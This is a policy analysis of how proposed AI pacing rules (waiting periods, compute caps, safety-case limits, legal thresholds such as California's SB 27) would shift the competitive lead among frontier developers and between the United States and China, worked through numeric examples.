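A waiting period slows research less than its length suggests, because the developer keeps working with its previous model. It loses only the difference between the new model's help and the old one's. Suppose again that the leader is at 20 units, the follower is at 14, and each gains 1 unit a month. Under a three-month wait, the leader does its research with a model at 17 and the follower with one at 11. If both depend equally on AI help, they lose about the same speed.

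Leaders and followers may not depend equally on AI models for their research. The AI Futures Project calculates that its nine-month version would slow progress less than its compute minimums at low levels of capability and more at high levels, because better models do more of the research. A leader whose models already do most of its research would then lose more speed than a follower that still relies on people.

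The comparison changes again if the follower can rent the leader's commercial models, since a rule might restrict only how a developer uses its own. If the leader releases its new model on the day it finishes training, the follower can rent a research assistant at 20 while the leader's own staff must use one at 17. After three months the leader is allowed to use the new model too, but by then it may have released a better one, which the follower can again use first. A rule that sounds equal would then have given the follower the better research tool, though the follower would still have fewer chips and would be paying its rival for the help.

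If the rule covers outside users as well, the follower has to wait with everyone else. Both firms then do research with the leader's model at 17, assuming the leader rents it out for that purpose. The follower is still better off than it would be with only its own models, but it no longer has better help than the leader.

Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's promise differ on whose use of a new model they restrict. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", which would seem to cover any user. The promise, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is only that "we will not apply that model to research" of this kind. The difference may not matter much for now, because Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, so rivals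 cannot easily rent them.

A leader under an internal-only rule could protect itself in the same way, by keeping each model private until the wait was over. It would lose some sales, but no competitor could use the model first. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes an amendment that would remove this option by barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Patel worries that leading labs will otherwise stop releasing anything close to their best models, because preparing a public product slows the research that matters most to them.

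Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it while American companies waited. The rule would then work much like one that covered outside users, provided the refusals were hard to get around. A rival could try to avoid them by splitting its research into ordinary-looking programming tasks. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a simpler rule with no fixed wait, under which labs could use only publicly released models for their own research. He calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from a report by the evaluation group METR. His rule would remove that head start, at least against rivals who could rent the public models.

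A waiting period also needs a definition of a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and use the model only for safety testing during the wait, which would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule applies once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Both leader and follower wait if that means the developer's own last model, but if it means the best model in the industry, a follower waits only when it is about to take the lead. Anthropic's promise, which covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", could be read either way. Followers would gain a good deal if a law copied the phrase and a regulator read it as the industry's frontier.

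annawang's version lets a developer continue training a model during its wait, partly because a ban on training would let unused improvements in algorithms build up. A company with plenty of chips could therefore keep them busy, and would lose less time than one that had planned to move straight on to using the finished model.

### How much delay the rules would cause

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several of these rules with its model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over AI research. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean estimate the delay to the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect from recursive self-improvement.

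| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on capabilities compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

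*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. These results fit Lifland's but are not independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

The estimates for waiting periods depend on favourable assumptions about the rules. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027, far sooner than Congress is likely to act, and that it applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid some waits by improving its models in small steps. The figure for the 14-day wait depends on Anthropic keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's numbers are medians from wide ranges, and he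 calls the uncertainty high. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that waiting periods would have less effect if AI speeds up AI research only modestly. Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate and assume that the cap starts in January 2027.

These figures all measure how much later a milestone arrives, but none gives a follower's position relative to the leader. Calculating that requires the delay for each firm. If a rule delayed the leader by four months and the follower by two, a six-month lead at that milestone would shrink to four months. If it delayed both by four months, the lead would stay at six. A 15 percent share cap and an absolute cap could each delay the leader by a year but delay the follower by very different amounts.

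The distinction helps to explain a disagreement over Anthropic's delay to pretraining. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" between companies a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In Lifland's model, the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right. If the leader in the two-firm example alone released its next model six weeks late, its lead at that release would fall from 6 months to about four and a half. But its researchers keep working during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost ground.

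Häggström found the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the levels he fears. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because some research would continue during each one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's price is poor evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the company to lose its lead.

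### Testing before release

Mandatory testing before release delays sales more than research. An equal wait for every release leaves the gap and the time lead unchanged. Unless the rule also covers internal use, a developer can use the untested model internally during the wait. Testing would then widen the difference between what a company has and what the public sees, without slowing the leader's work on its next model.

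Tests may take longer for some developers than for others. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find in a short period, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents. If testing took three months for the leader's model but two for the follower's, because testers already knew models at that level, the leader's 6-month lead in released products would fall to 5 months. A shortage of qualified testers could have a similar effect if the leader's models were always of a kind that nobody had tested before. But a leader with its own large testing staff might be better prepared and pass sooner.

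Anthropic's current pause is a voluntary limit on release alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Constantin adds that the pause delayed some launches. Competitors can use that time to match Anthropic's public models, but the pause does not stop Anthropic from using better models in its own research.

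Amodei would also let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable. A block would not slow developers equally, since it would stop one company while the others could continue.

### Limits tied to safety

Under a *safety case* rule, a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt if outside auditors find the argument weak. A limit on estimated risk is similar but allows risk up to a set level. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month. Amodei's capability thresholds are also similar, because a developer could cross one only if its safety and security had improved enough.

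These rules hold every developer to the same standard but let each go as fast as it can while meeting it, so speeds can differ. Suppose one such rule limits risk to 1 percent a month. If each unit of progress creates a 2 percent risk at the leader and a 1 percent risk at the follower, the leader may gain half a unit a month and the follower a whole one, and the 6-unit gap closes in a year. If the risks are reversed, the leader may gain 1 unit a month and the follower half a unit. After a year, the gap is 12 units, and the follower needs 24 months to cover it.

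The effect on the lead thus depends on whether the leader is also ahead in safety. There is some reason to think it currently is. Karpf describes Anthropic as both the leader and the company whose safety practices the others would have to adopt. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But Anthropic delayed its own training run partly to protect the next model better, and it has held back releases because its misuse filters were not good enough. Its safety work may be ahead of its rivals' but still behind what its own models require.

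Safety research is also easier to share than a lead in capability. Amodei wants companies to publish safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and a follower that adopted them could catch up in safety without inventing much itself. It might also find it easier to show that its model is safe, because a weaker model can usually do less harm. An equally careful leader could then face a stricter limit just because its model was more capable.

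In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal rule, but warned that it would be hard to carry out well. By November, Westover (2026), writing for the same group in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, was arguing against relying on such a limit soon. He thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors who took that seriously would have to stop the leader as soon as its models became dangerous, while followers below that level carried on, so the rule would work as a capability ceiling. Westover instead expects unclear standards and pressure to continue to lead auditors to approve dangerous models. The rule would then barely slow the leader, and a follower with less persuasive paperwork might be the only one to wait.

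## Which developers the rule reaches, on paper and in practice

Most real proposals bind only developers above some threshold of revenue, spending or training compute. Amodei relied on this when he told Baker that Anthropic's proposals help challengers, citing the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. Whether a threshold helps a follower depends on how much the follower can grow before reaching it.

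### Below the line and above it

Suppose again that the leader is 6 units ahead, that each firm gains 1 unit a month, and that the rule halves the speed of any firm it covers. A follower that stays below the rule's threshold catches up in 12 months. If it crosses the threshold after 4 months, the gap has shrunk to 4 units and stays there, because both firms now move at half speed. The follower then needs 8 months to reach the point where the leader is now. That lag is shorter than the 12 months it would have been if the rule had covered both firms from the start, but longer than the 6 months it was before the rule.

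The threshold can also discourage firms below it from growing. In the chip example, the leader has 300,000 chips and the follower 100,000, and each uses 60 percent for research. Suppose a rule limits research to 15 percent of a firm's chips, but only for firms with more than 100,000. The follower keeps its 60,000 research chips while the leader drops to 45,000, so the follower gains 1 unit a month and the leader 0.87. But if the follower buys one more chip, it has to cut its research to 15,000 chips, which halves its speed. It would then need 400,000 chips, a third more than the leader owns, to do research as fast as it did with 100,000.

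A follower in this position has a good reason to stay small. With 100,000 chips, it would need nearly four years to close a 6-unit gap. It could not take on many more customers in that time, so the leader might be happy for it to stay small.

Legislators could avoid the cliff by applying the cap only to chips above the threshold, as an income tax applies a higher rate only to income above a certain level. A firm with 200,000 chips could use 60 percent of the first 100,000 and 15 percent of the rest for research, or 75,000 in all, so adding chips would always increase the number it could use for research. An absolute cap needs no separate threshold, because it does not affect a firm whose research is below the cap.

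### The thresholds as they stand

Laws usually measure training compute in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform while training a model. A threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Test for the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the European Commission | None | Enforceable since August |
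| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Passed in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| California's SB 27 | Above 10^25 | More than $1 billion of frontier R&D spending in 12 months | Introduced on December 7 |

Only SB 27 would directly limit the pace of development. The two state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer could lose European sales as a result, but the Act doesn't limit how fast it can develop models.

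According to European Commission guidelines (2025), a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate other models too. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) finds that the law may also cover models never released publicly.

The definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* count compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. They also count affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't escape the stricter duties by splitting itself up. New York originally identified large developers by compute, but the legislature replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the change on March 27, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance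 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The choice between a revenue threshold and an R&D spending threshold matters most for a well-funded newcomer. A lab that has raised $3 billion but has no product escapes the stricter duties in SB 53, however large its models are. SB 27 would cover that lab once it had spent $1 billion on frontier research in a year, but would exempt a company with huge revenue and a modest research programme. Research spending is probably the better test for a pacing rule because it is closer to what determines speed, but it gives less protection to challengers funded to overtake the leaders.

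A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as training runs grow. A startup whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months if its training compute grew fourfold a year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Meanwhile, better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, so some models the threshold was meant to cover can now fall below it.

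Sacks objects to the first effect. In October he attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that set a compute threshold of 10^25. He warned in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He has a point about any threshold based on compute alone, but his objection is weaker against SB 27, because few startups spend $1 billion a year on frontier research.

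Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects opponents to still call SB 27 regulatory capture, along with AB 1, a companion bill that would lower SB 53's model threshold to 10^25. He answers that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is a good answer for small companies, but not for a company that spends $900 million a year and wants to join those three.

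The definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. A follower planning a large training run would want to know well before ordering chips whether the law will cover it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of companies among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

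### Ways around SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains two of the designs already described, a share cap on R&D compute and a waiting period. Both would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) and think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. They have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their long list of loopholes is more credible than it would be from an opponent.

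Their main concern is the exemption for models trained on less than 10^25 operations. A company could avoid the wait by doing its AI research with a model just under that limit. They think a newly trained small model can probably already outperform the larger models still available under the wait, which would be several months old. If companies could get around the compute cap in the same way, the bill would achieve even less. The developer with the best algorithms, which is likely to be the leader, would lose the least by switching to small models.

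A related gap in the spending test is more useful to followers. Only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $1.5 billion on AI research, $600 million of it on smaller models, would have a qualifying total of $900 million and be exempt from both limits. A leader that spends many times the threshold could hardly shift enough of its research to smaller models to fall below it. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News, describes the bill as aimed at the five fastest-moving labs, but the number it covers would depend partly on how research spending is counted.

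Because the definition uses a 12-month spending total, a company just over the line could move in and out of the cap. Suppose it spends $900 million on research compute and $300 million on research staff. If the cap cuts its research compute to a quarter, its total falls to $525 million. After a year at that level it would no longer meet the definition, and unless the final text prevents this, it could return to full speed until its spending crossed the line again. The leader would stay capped because its spending would remain over the line even after the cut.

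A covered developer might also pass its research to companies the bill does not cover. A startup could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and its work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues mainly worry that the results would return to the developer. The effect on competition depends on who keeps the results. If the startup uses them for its own models, the bill has given a challenger help from a better model than the leader's own staff may use. If it sells them to the leader, it acts as an outside research department, and the richest developer can hire the most startups. SB 53's rule about affiliates would not solve this, because an independent contractor is not an affiliate.

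The bill's measure of compute creates another inequality. It counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. According to Lifland and colleagues, a developer could choose its method and assign its chips to minimize the research share it reports. Developers with a wider mix of chips have more ways to do this, so two companies could report 15 percent while doing different amounts of research.

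Independent verification of the compute reports would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit, so the cap would slow honest companies more than dishonest ones. Penalties would be civil, with fines of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. Only the attorney general could enforce them.

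Congress might remove the limits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it yet.

### Developers abroad

Chinese companies are the largest group that an American slowdown would leave uncovered. Some American laws reach them on paper. The RAISE Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which would include a Chinese model sold there. But a regulator in New York or California has no practical way to count research chips in a Chinese data centre.

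Congress could bar developers that exceed a speed limit from selling models in the United States. Those in China that ignored the limit would lose American customers but would not have to slow down. The leading American companies would be better protected at home but would lose ground to Chinese developers in capability. The protection would be incomplete, because anyone can download the models that Chinese companies give away.

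The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, because China would have less to gain from distillation and theft.

Those two figures allow a rough calculation for partial slowdowns. Suppose the American lead is 6 units and both countries now gain 1 unit a month. If China would need 12 months to cover the 6 units after an American halt, it gains half a unit a month by its own efforts and the other half from American work. Suppose the half from American work shrinks in proportion to American speed. At half speed, the Americans then gain 0.5 units a month and the Chinese 0.75, so the lead lasts 24 months. That delays American progress by 12 months, the same as a complete halt until China catches up. On these assumptions, the United States can delay its progress by about a year in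 total before losing its lead, however it spreads out the delay. This fits the project's view that slowing down alone can gain "at most a year or so".

The project gives two reasons why slowing down might do less harm to the American lead over China. If China were about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again. And their security is currently too weak to keep a determined state out, so if a company races to a dangerous capability, China may steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead at the most advanced levels. The second argument depends on companies using the extra time to fix their security.

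Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the idea that speed produces a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that disappears so fast. His figures are from 2025, and the lead is still several months by later estimates. His argument also poses a problem for supporters of a slowdown, because a lead that disappears quickly leaves little time for one.

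Parrack thinks the real American advantage is compute, and that the lead in months is the wrong thing to worry about. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a lead of several years. As AI models do more of the research, extra chips do the work of extra researchers, so the United States could give up part of its lead and still match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its compute. It could also deploy about nine times as much AI in the economy and the military. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount once, it would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If four American companies each had to match it, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

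The tighter the limit, the less of this advantage survives. Parrack's American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival. If the Chinese lab uses 60 percent of its chips for research and a share cap holds the American lab to 15 percent, the American lab has slightly fewer research chips and, by the square-root rule, is about 6 percent slower. A cap as strict as the one Larsen and Dean propose would therefore remove nearly all of the advantage in research speed, but none of the advantage in deployment.

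One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Under the same assumptions, if four American companies each held a quarter of the country's compute, each would do research only three quarters as fast as the pooled Chinese project. A 6-month American lead would then last about two years, even if China learned nothing more from American work. An antitrust exemption that let American companies pool their research would restore the advantage, but it would also end most of the competition between them.

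The second objection is that American controls on chip exports might fail during the slowdown. If the Chinese lab's compute doubled, the capped American lab would be two thirds as fast. A government could respond by loosening the cap if it noticed in time.

The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, and here too the difficulty is noticing in time. The plan to speed up again when China gets close requires a good estimate of how close it is. The project puts the gap at 4 to 8 months, and Chinese labs may have models they have not released. A cautious government would have to plan for the low end and would probably end the slowdown well before it had used its full year.

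Leaving China out of the slowdown weakens the American leaders' position overall, at least in capability. A leader worried about its position would want either no slowdown or one that came with a ban on Chinese models.

### Enforcement company by company

The people who enforce a rule can also treat developers unequally. In June 2026, the federal government showed that it could already restrict models without a pacing law. According to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

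In both cases the government dealt with one company about particular models. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products. A ban on sales alone would not stop research, but if research had stopped too, Anthropic would have lost about a tenth of a 6-month lead. OpenAI faced a request and could still release its model to some customers. The models may have posed different risks, so the difference in treatment does not prove favouritism. But without a common, published standard, a competitor cannot tell whether the government would have treated it the same way.

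AB 1 would give California a similar power. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. This power may be necessary in an emergency, but like the federal block Amodei proposes, it would stop one company at a time.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a well-run limit on risk to a fixed compute cap, but it grants that a hostile government would find the cap harder to abuse. Under a safety-case rule, an assessor has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and a biased judgement can look like an honest mistake. An official who wanted to hold back one company could ask it for more evidence than they asked of another. The project suggests averaging the estimates of several assessors and giving each assessor the same weight for every company. That would dilute one assessor's bias but not a bias they all shared.

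Enforcing a compute cap depends mainly on whether a company used more than a set share of its chips for research, such as 15 percent. A government could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but an auditor or a whistleblower could show that the company's figure was wrong, which would be evidence of favouritism.

Someone still has to judge which work counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if its main purpose is safety, but an auditor could still treat one company's edge cases more leniently than another's. About every two weeks, each company would publish its totals, the ratios it uses to compare different chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count. A rival could then see whether the auditor had let another company's model training pass as safety work.

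A government could also set the common percentage with one company in mind. For example, a low share cap is hardest on developers with few customers, so an official who disliked such a company might choose 10 percent over 20. But the same number would apply to every other developer above the threshold, and they would all have reason to object.

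## How followers catch up, and whether a slowdown leaves them the means

A rule that slows every developer's research in the same proportion can still change the gap between them, because followers also draw on the leader's work. They read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, pay to use those models as assistants and sometimes steal from it. They also gain when a given capability becomes cheaper to build, partly because of methods the leader found. A slowdown in research may leave much of this spillover untouched, in which case it would affect the lead differently from a rule that slowed the spillover as well.

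### The two-firm example with spillover

This version of the example also uses invented numbers. The leader still gains 1 unit a month. The follower gains 0.4 units a month from its own research, plus a tenth of the gap, since a firm that is further behind has more to copy. When the gap is 6 units, the follower gains 0.6 units a month from the leader's work and 1 unit in total, so the gap stays the same and the leader stays 6 months ahead. A follower 10 units behind would gain 1.4 units a month and narrow the gap, while one 2 units behind would gain only 0.6 and fall further behind.

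Suppose a rule halves both firms' own research but not spillover. At first the leader gains 0.5 units a month and the follower 0.8, so the gap shrinks. It settles at 3 units, where the follower gets 0.2 from its own research and 0.3 from spillover. Both firms then advance 0.5 units a month, so the follower needs 6 months to cover the 3 units, the same as before the rule. If the rule halves spillover too, the gap stays at 6 units and the time lead doubles to 12 months, as it did in the version without spillover.

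The gap at which the two firms settle is

gap = s(gL − gF)/d.

Here *gL* and *gF* are the units a month that the leader and the follower would gain from their own research without a rule. The rule allows a fraction *s* of that speed, and the follower closes a fraction *d* of the gap each month through spillover. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed, s · gL, gives the lead in months, (gL − gF)/(d · gL). Because *s* cancels out, a limit on research alone eventually has no effect on that lead in this model, however strict the limit is, as long as some research continues.

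| Rule | Where the gap settles | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 units | 6 months |
| Research halved, spillover unchanged | 3 units | 6 months |
| Research and spillover both halved | 6 units | 12 months |
| Full pause on research, spillover unchanged | Halves about every 7 months | The follower never quite draws level |

A short rule might end before the firms reach these values. After a year at half speed with spillover unchanged, the gap is still 3.9 units. The time lead rises before it falls. On the rule's first day, the follower needs about 8.5 months to reach the leader's position, because its research slows immediately while the gap is still 6 units. After a year, it needs about 7 months.

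The result does not depend much on how the copying works. Suppose the follower does no research of its own but can reproduce whatever the leader had six months ago. It then trails the leader by 6 units at full speed and 3 units at half speed, but it is six months behind in both cases.

A follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because at a gap of zero there is nothing left to copy. But copying can bring it close enough for a lucky breakthrough to put it ahead. A breakthrough worth 4 units is enough for a follower 3 units behind, but not for one 6 units behind. At half speed, breakthroughs would also come half as often, so the follower's chance of overtaking by a given date could rise or fall. Its chance of overtaking before the leader reached a given capability level would rise. By the second measure, a slowdown that didn't reduce spillover would weaken the leader's position.

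### What a rule does to each channel

A slowdown affects *published research* with a delay. Followers can keep learning from existing papers, but new ones appear less often because the leader runs fewer experiments. A follower covered by the slowdown also needs compute to test what it reads, so a cap on its research compute slows this learning somewhat even in the first months. Publication also helps leaders. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July, it planned to release the weights within two weeks. Any American developer could then study them.

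*Distillation*, which means training on a stronger model's answers to many questions and tasks, is more direct. It lets a follower avoid much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models.

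A cap on research compute does little to stop distillation, because the leader's models stay on sale. It might even make distillation cheaper, since a capped leader has more chips for serving customers and may cut its prices to keep them in use. A follower under the same rule would have to train on the leader's outputs within its own cap, but copying an ability usually takes less compute than discovering it, so the cap would probably slow distillation less than original research. A limit on new releases would restrict distillation, because followers could extract only the abilities of models the leader has already released, even if its research continued at full speed.

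None of the designs discussed so far restricts hiring. A slowdown could make each researcher a follower hires from the leader more useful, because methods go out of date more slowly. If a researcher left the leader three months ago, their knowledge is behind by three months' worth of normal progress at full speed, but by only one and a half months' worth at half speed. But if the leader spends less on research compute, it has more money to keep its staff.

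*Theft* can wipe out a lead in a day. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both hope a slowdown would give labs time to improve their security.

A slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal the leader's weights. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a month and the leader is 12 months from a dangerous capability, the chance that its weights are stolen before then is about 22 percent. At half speed, the leader needs 24 months, and the chance rises to 38 percent. To bring it back to 22 percent, the leader has to cut the monthly risk to about 1 percent.

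*Rented access* lets a follower use a model it could not have built to help with its research. Epoch AI recently tested six models on 11 tasks from its own research and design work, giving each model one attempt per task and about the same context a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The test is small, but it suggests that a follower with no access to closed models would have noticeably worse help. A compute cap leaves the benefit of rented access in place, while a waiting period can remove or enlarge it, depending on whose use of a new model it restricts.

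Followers also buy training material. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count purchased reinforcement-learning environments among the ways Chinese developers draw on the United States. These environments are practice tasks, usually with automatic scoring, on which a model improves by trial and error. Most of the companies that sell them are not frontier developers, so a limit on frontier developers would not apply to them. If the leaders bought less, these sellers might look harder for other customers.

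The last channel is the *falling cost of a given capability*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any other transformative technology. Part of the drop comes from copying and part from better chips, better algorithms and competition. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, compares the cost of running open-weight models with that of the older closed models they matched on cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving can be much smaller, as with Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later and cost $6.12.

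Those are prices for using a model, but a new company needs the cost of building one to fall. Suppose it would cost $900 million to match the leader today, and that the figure drops by two thirds every year. With or without a rule, a newcomer with $100 million can afford it after two years. By then the leader will have gained another 24 units without a rule, but only 12 at half speed, so the rule halves the gap the newcomer still has to close.

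A slowdown would probably slow this fall in cost somewhat. It would not directly affect chipmakers, but a cap on capabilities research would restrict much of the work on more efficient training. If costs fell half as fast, the newcomer would need four years and would again arrive 24 units behind.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from 2 months to more than 8, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the American frontier in the spring. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it appeared to be only about 2 months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On its test of translating programs between languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5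 scored 78 percent. On three mathematics competitions, the two models were within 3 points of each other.

CAISI's figure is the better guide to general ability, because a developer has an incentive to publish the tests on which its model does well. A model trained on another model's answers may also look stronger on familiar kinds of questions than on new ones.

Kimi K3 shows how far the measures can diverge. Axios reports that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and cost 40 percent less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. These results would naturally have suggested a lag of a month or two.

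The cybersecurity results were quite different. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models used about 20 to take full control of the program, and K3 did so with none. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work a month earlier.

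By October, an open-weight model had closed much of that distance. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 165. Epoch AI bases its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on these scores, though some come from only a few tests. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

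The House Homeland Security Committee writes that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. It cites a September report by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, but it is more alarming that followers took only about half a year to approach models that AISI had described as some of the largest jumps it had seen.

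The lag has been fairly steady across all subjects, averaging seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap for open models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

If followers copy a constant share of the gap each month, as in the example, their lag should stay roughly steady. It would also stay steady if they did all their own research and happened to keep pace, so a steady lag alone does not show how much they depend on the leaders. For China, tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore separate homegrown capabilities from those derived from American chips, models and know-how.

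In the formula, a follower's mix of research and spillover affects how quickly it would catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that gains 0.7 units a month from its own research and closes 5 percent of the gap each month through spillover settles 6 months behind. So does one that gains only 0.1 units from research and closes 15 percent of the gap. If the leader stopped and the followers did not, the first would catch up in about 7 months. The second would need about 15, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

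### Changes of order among American developers

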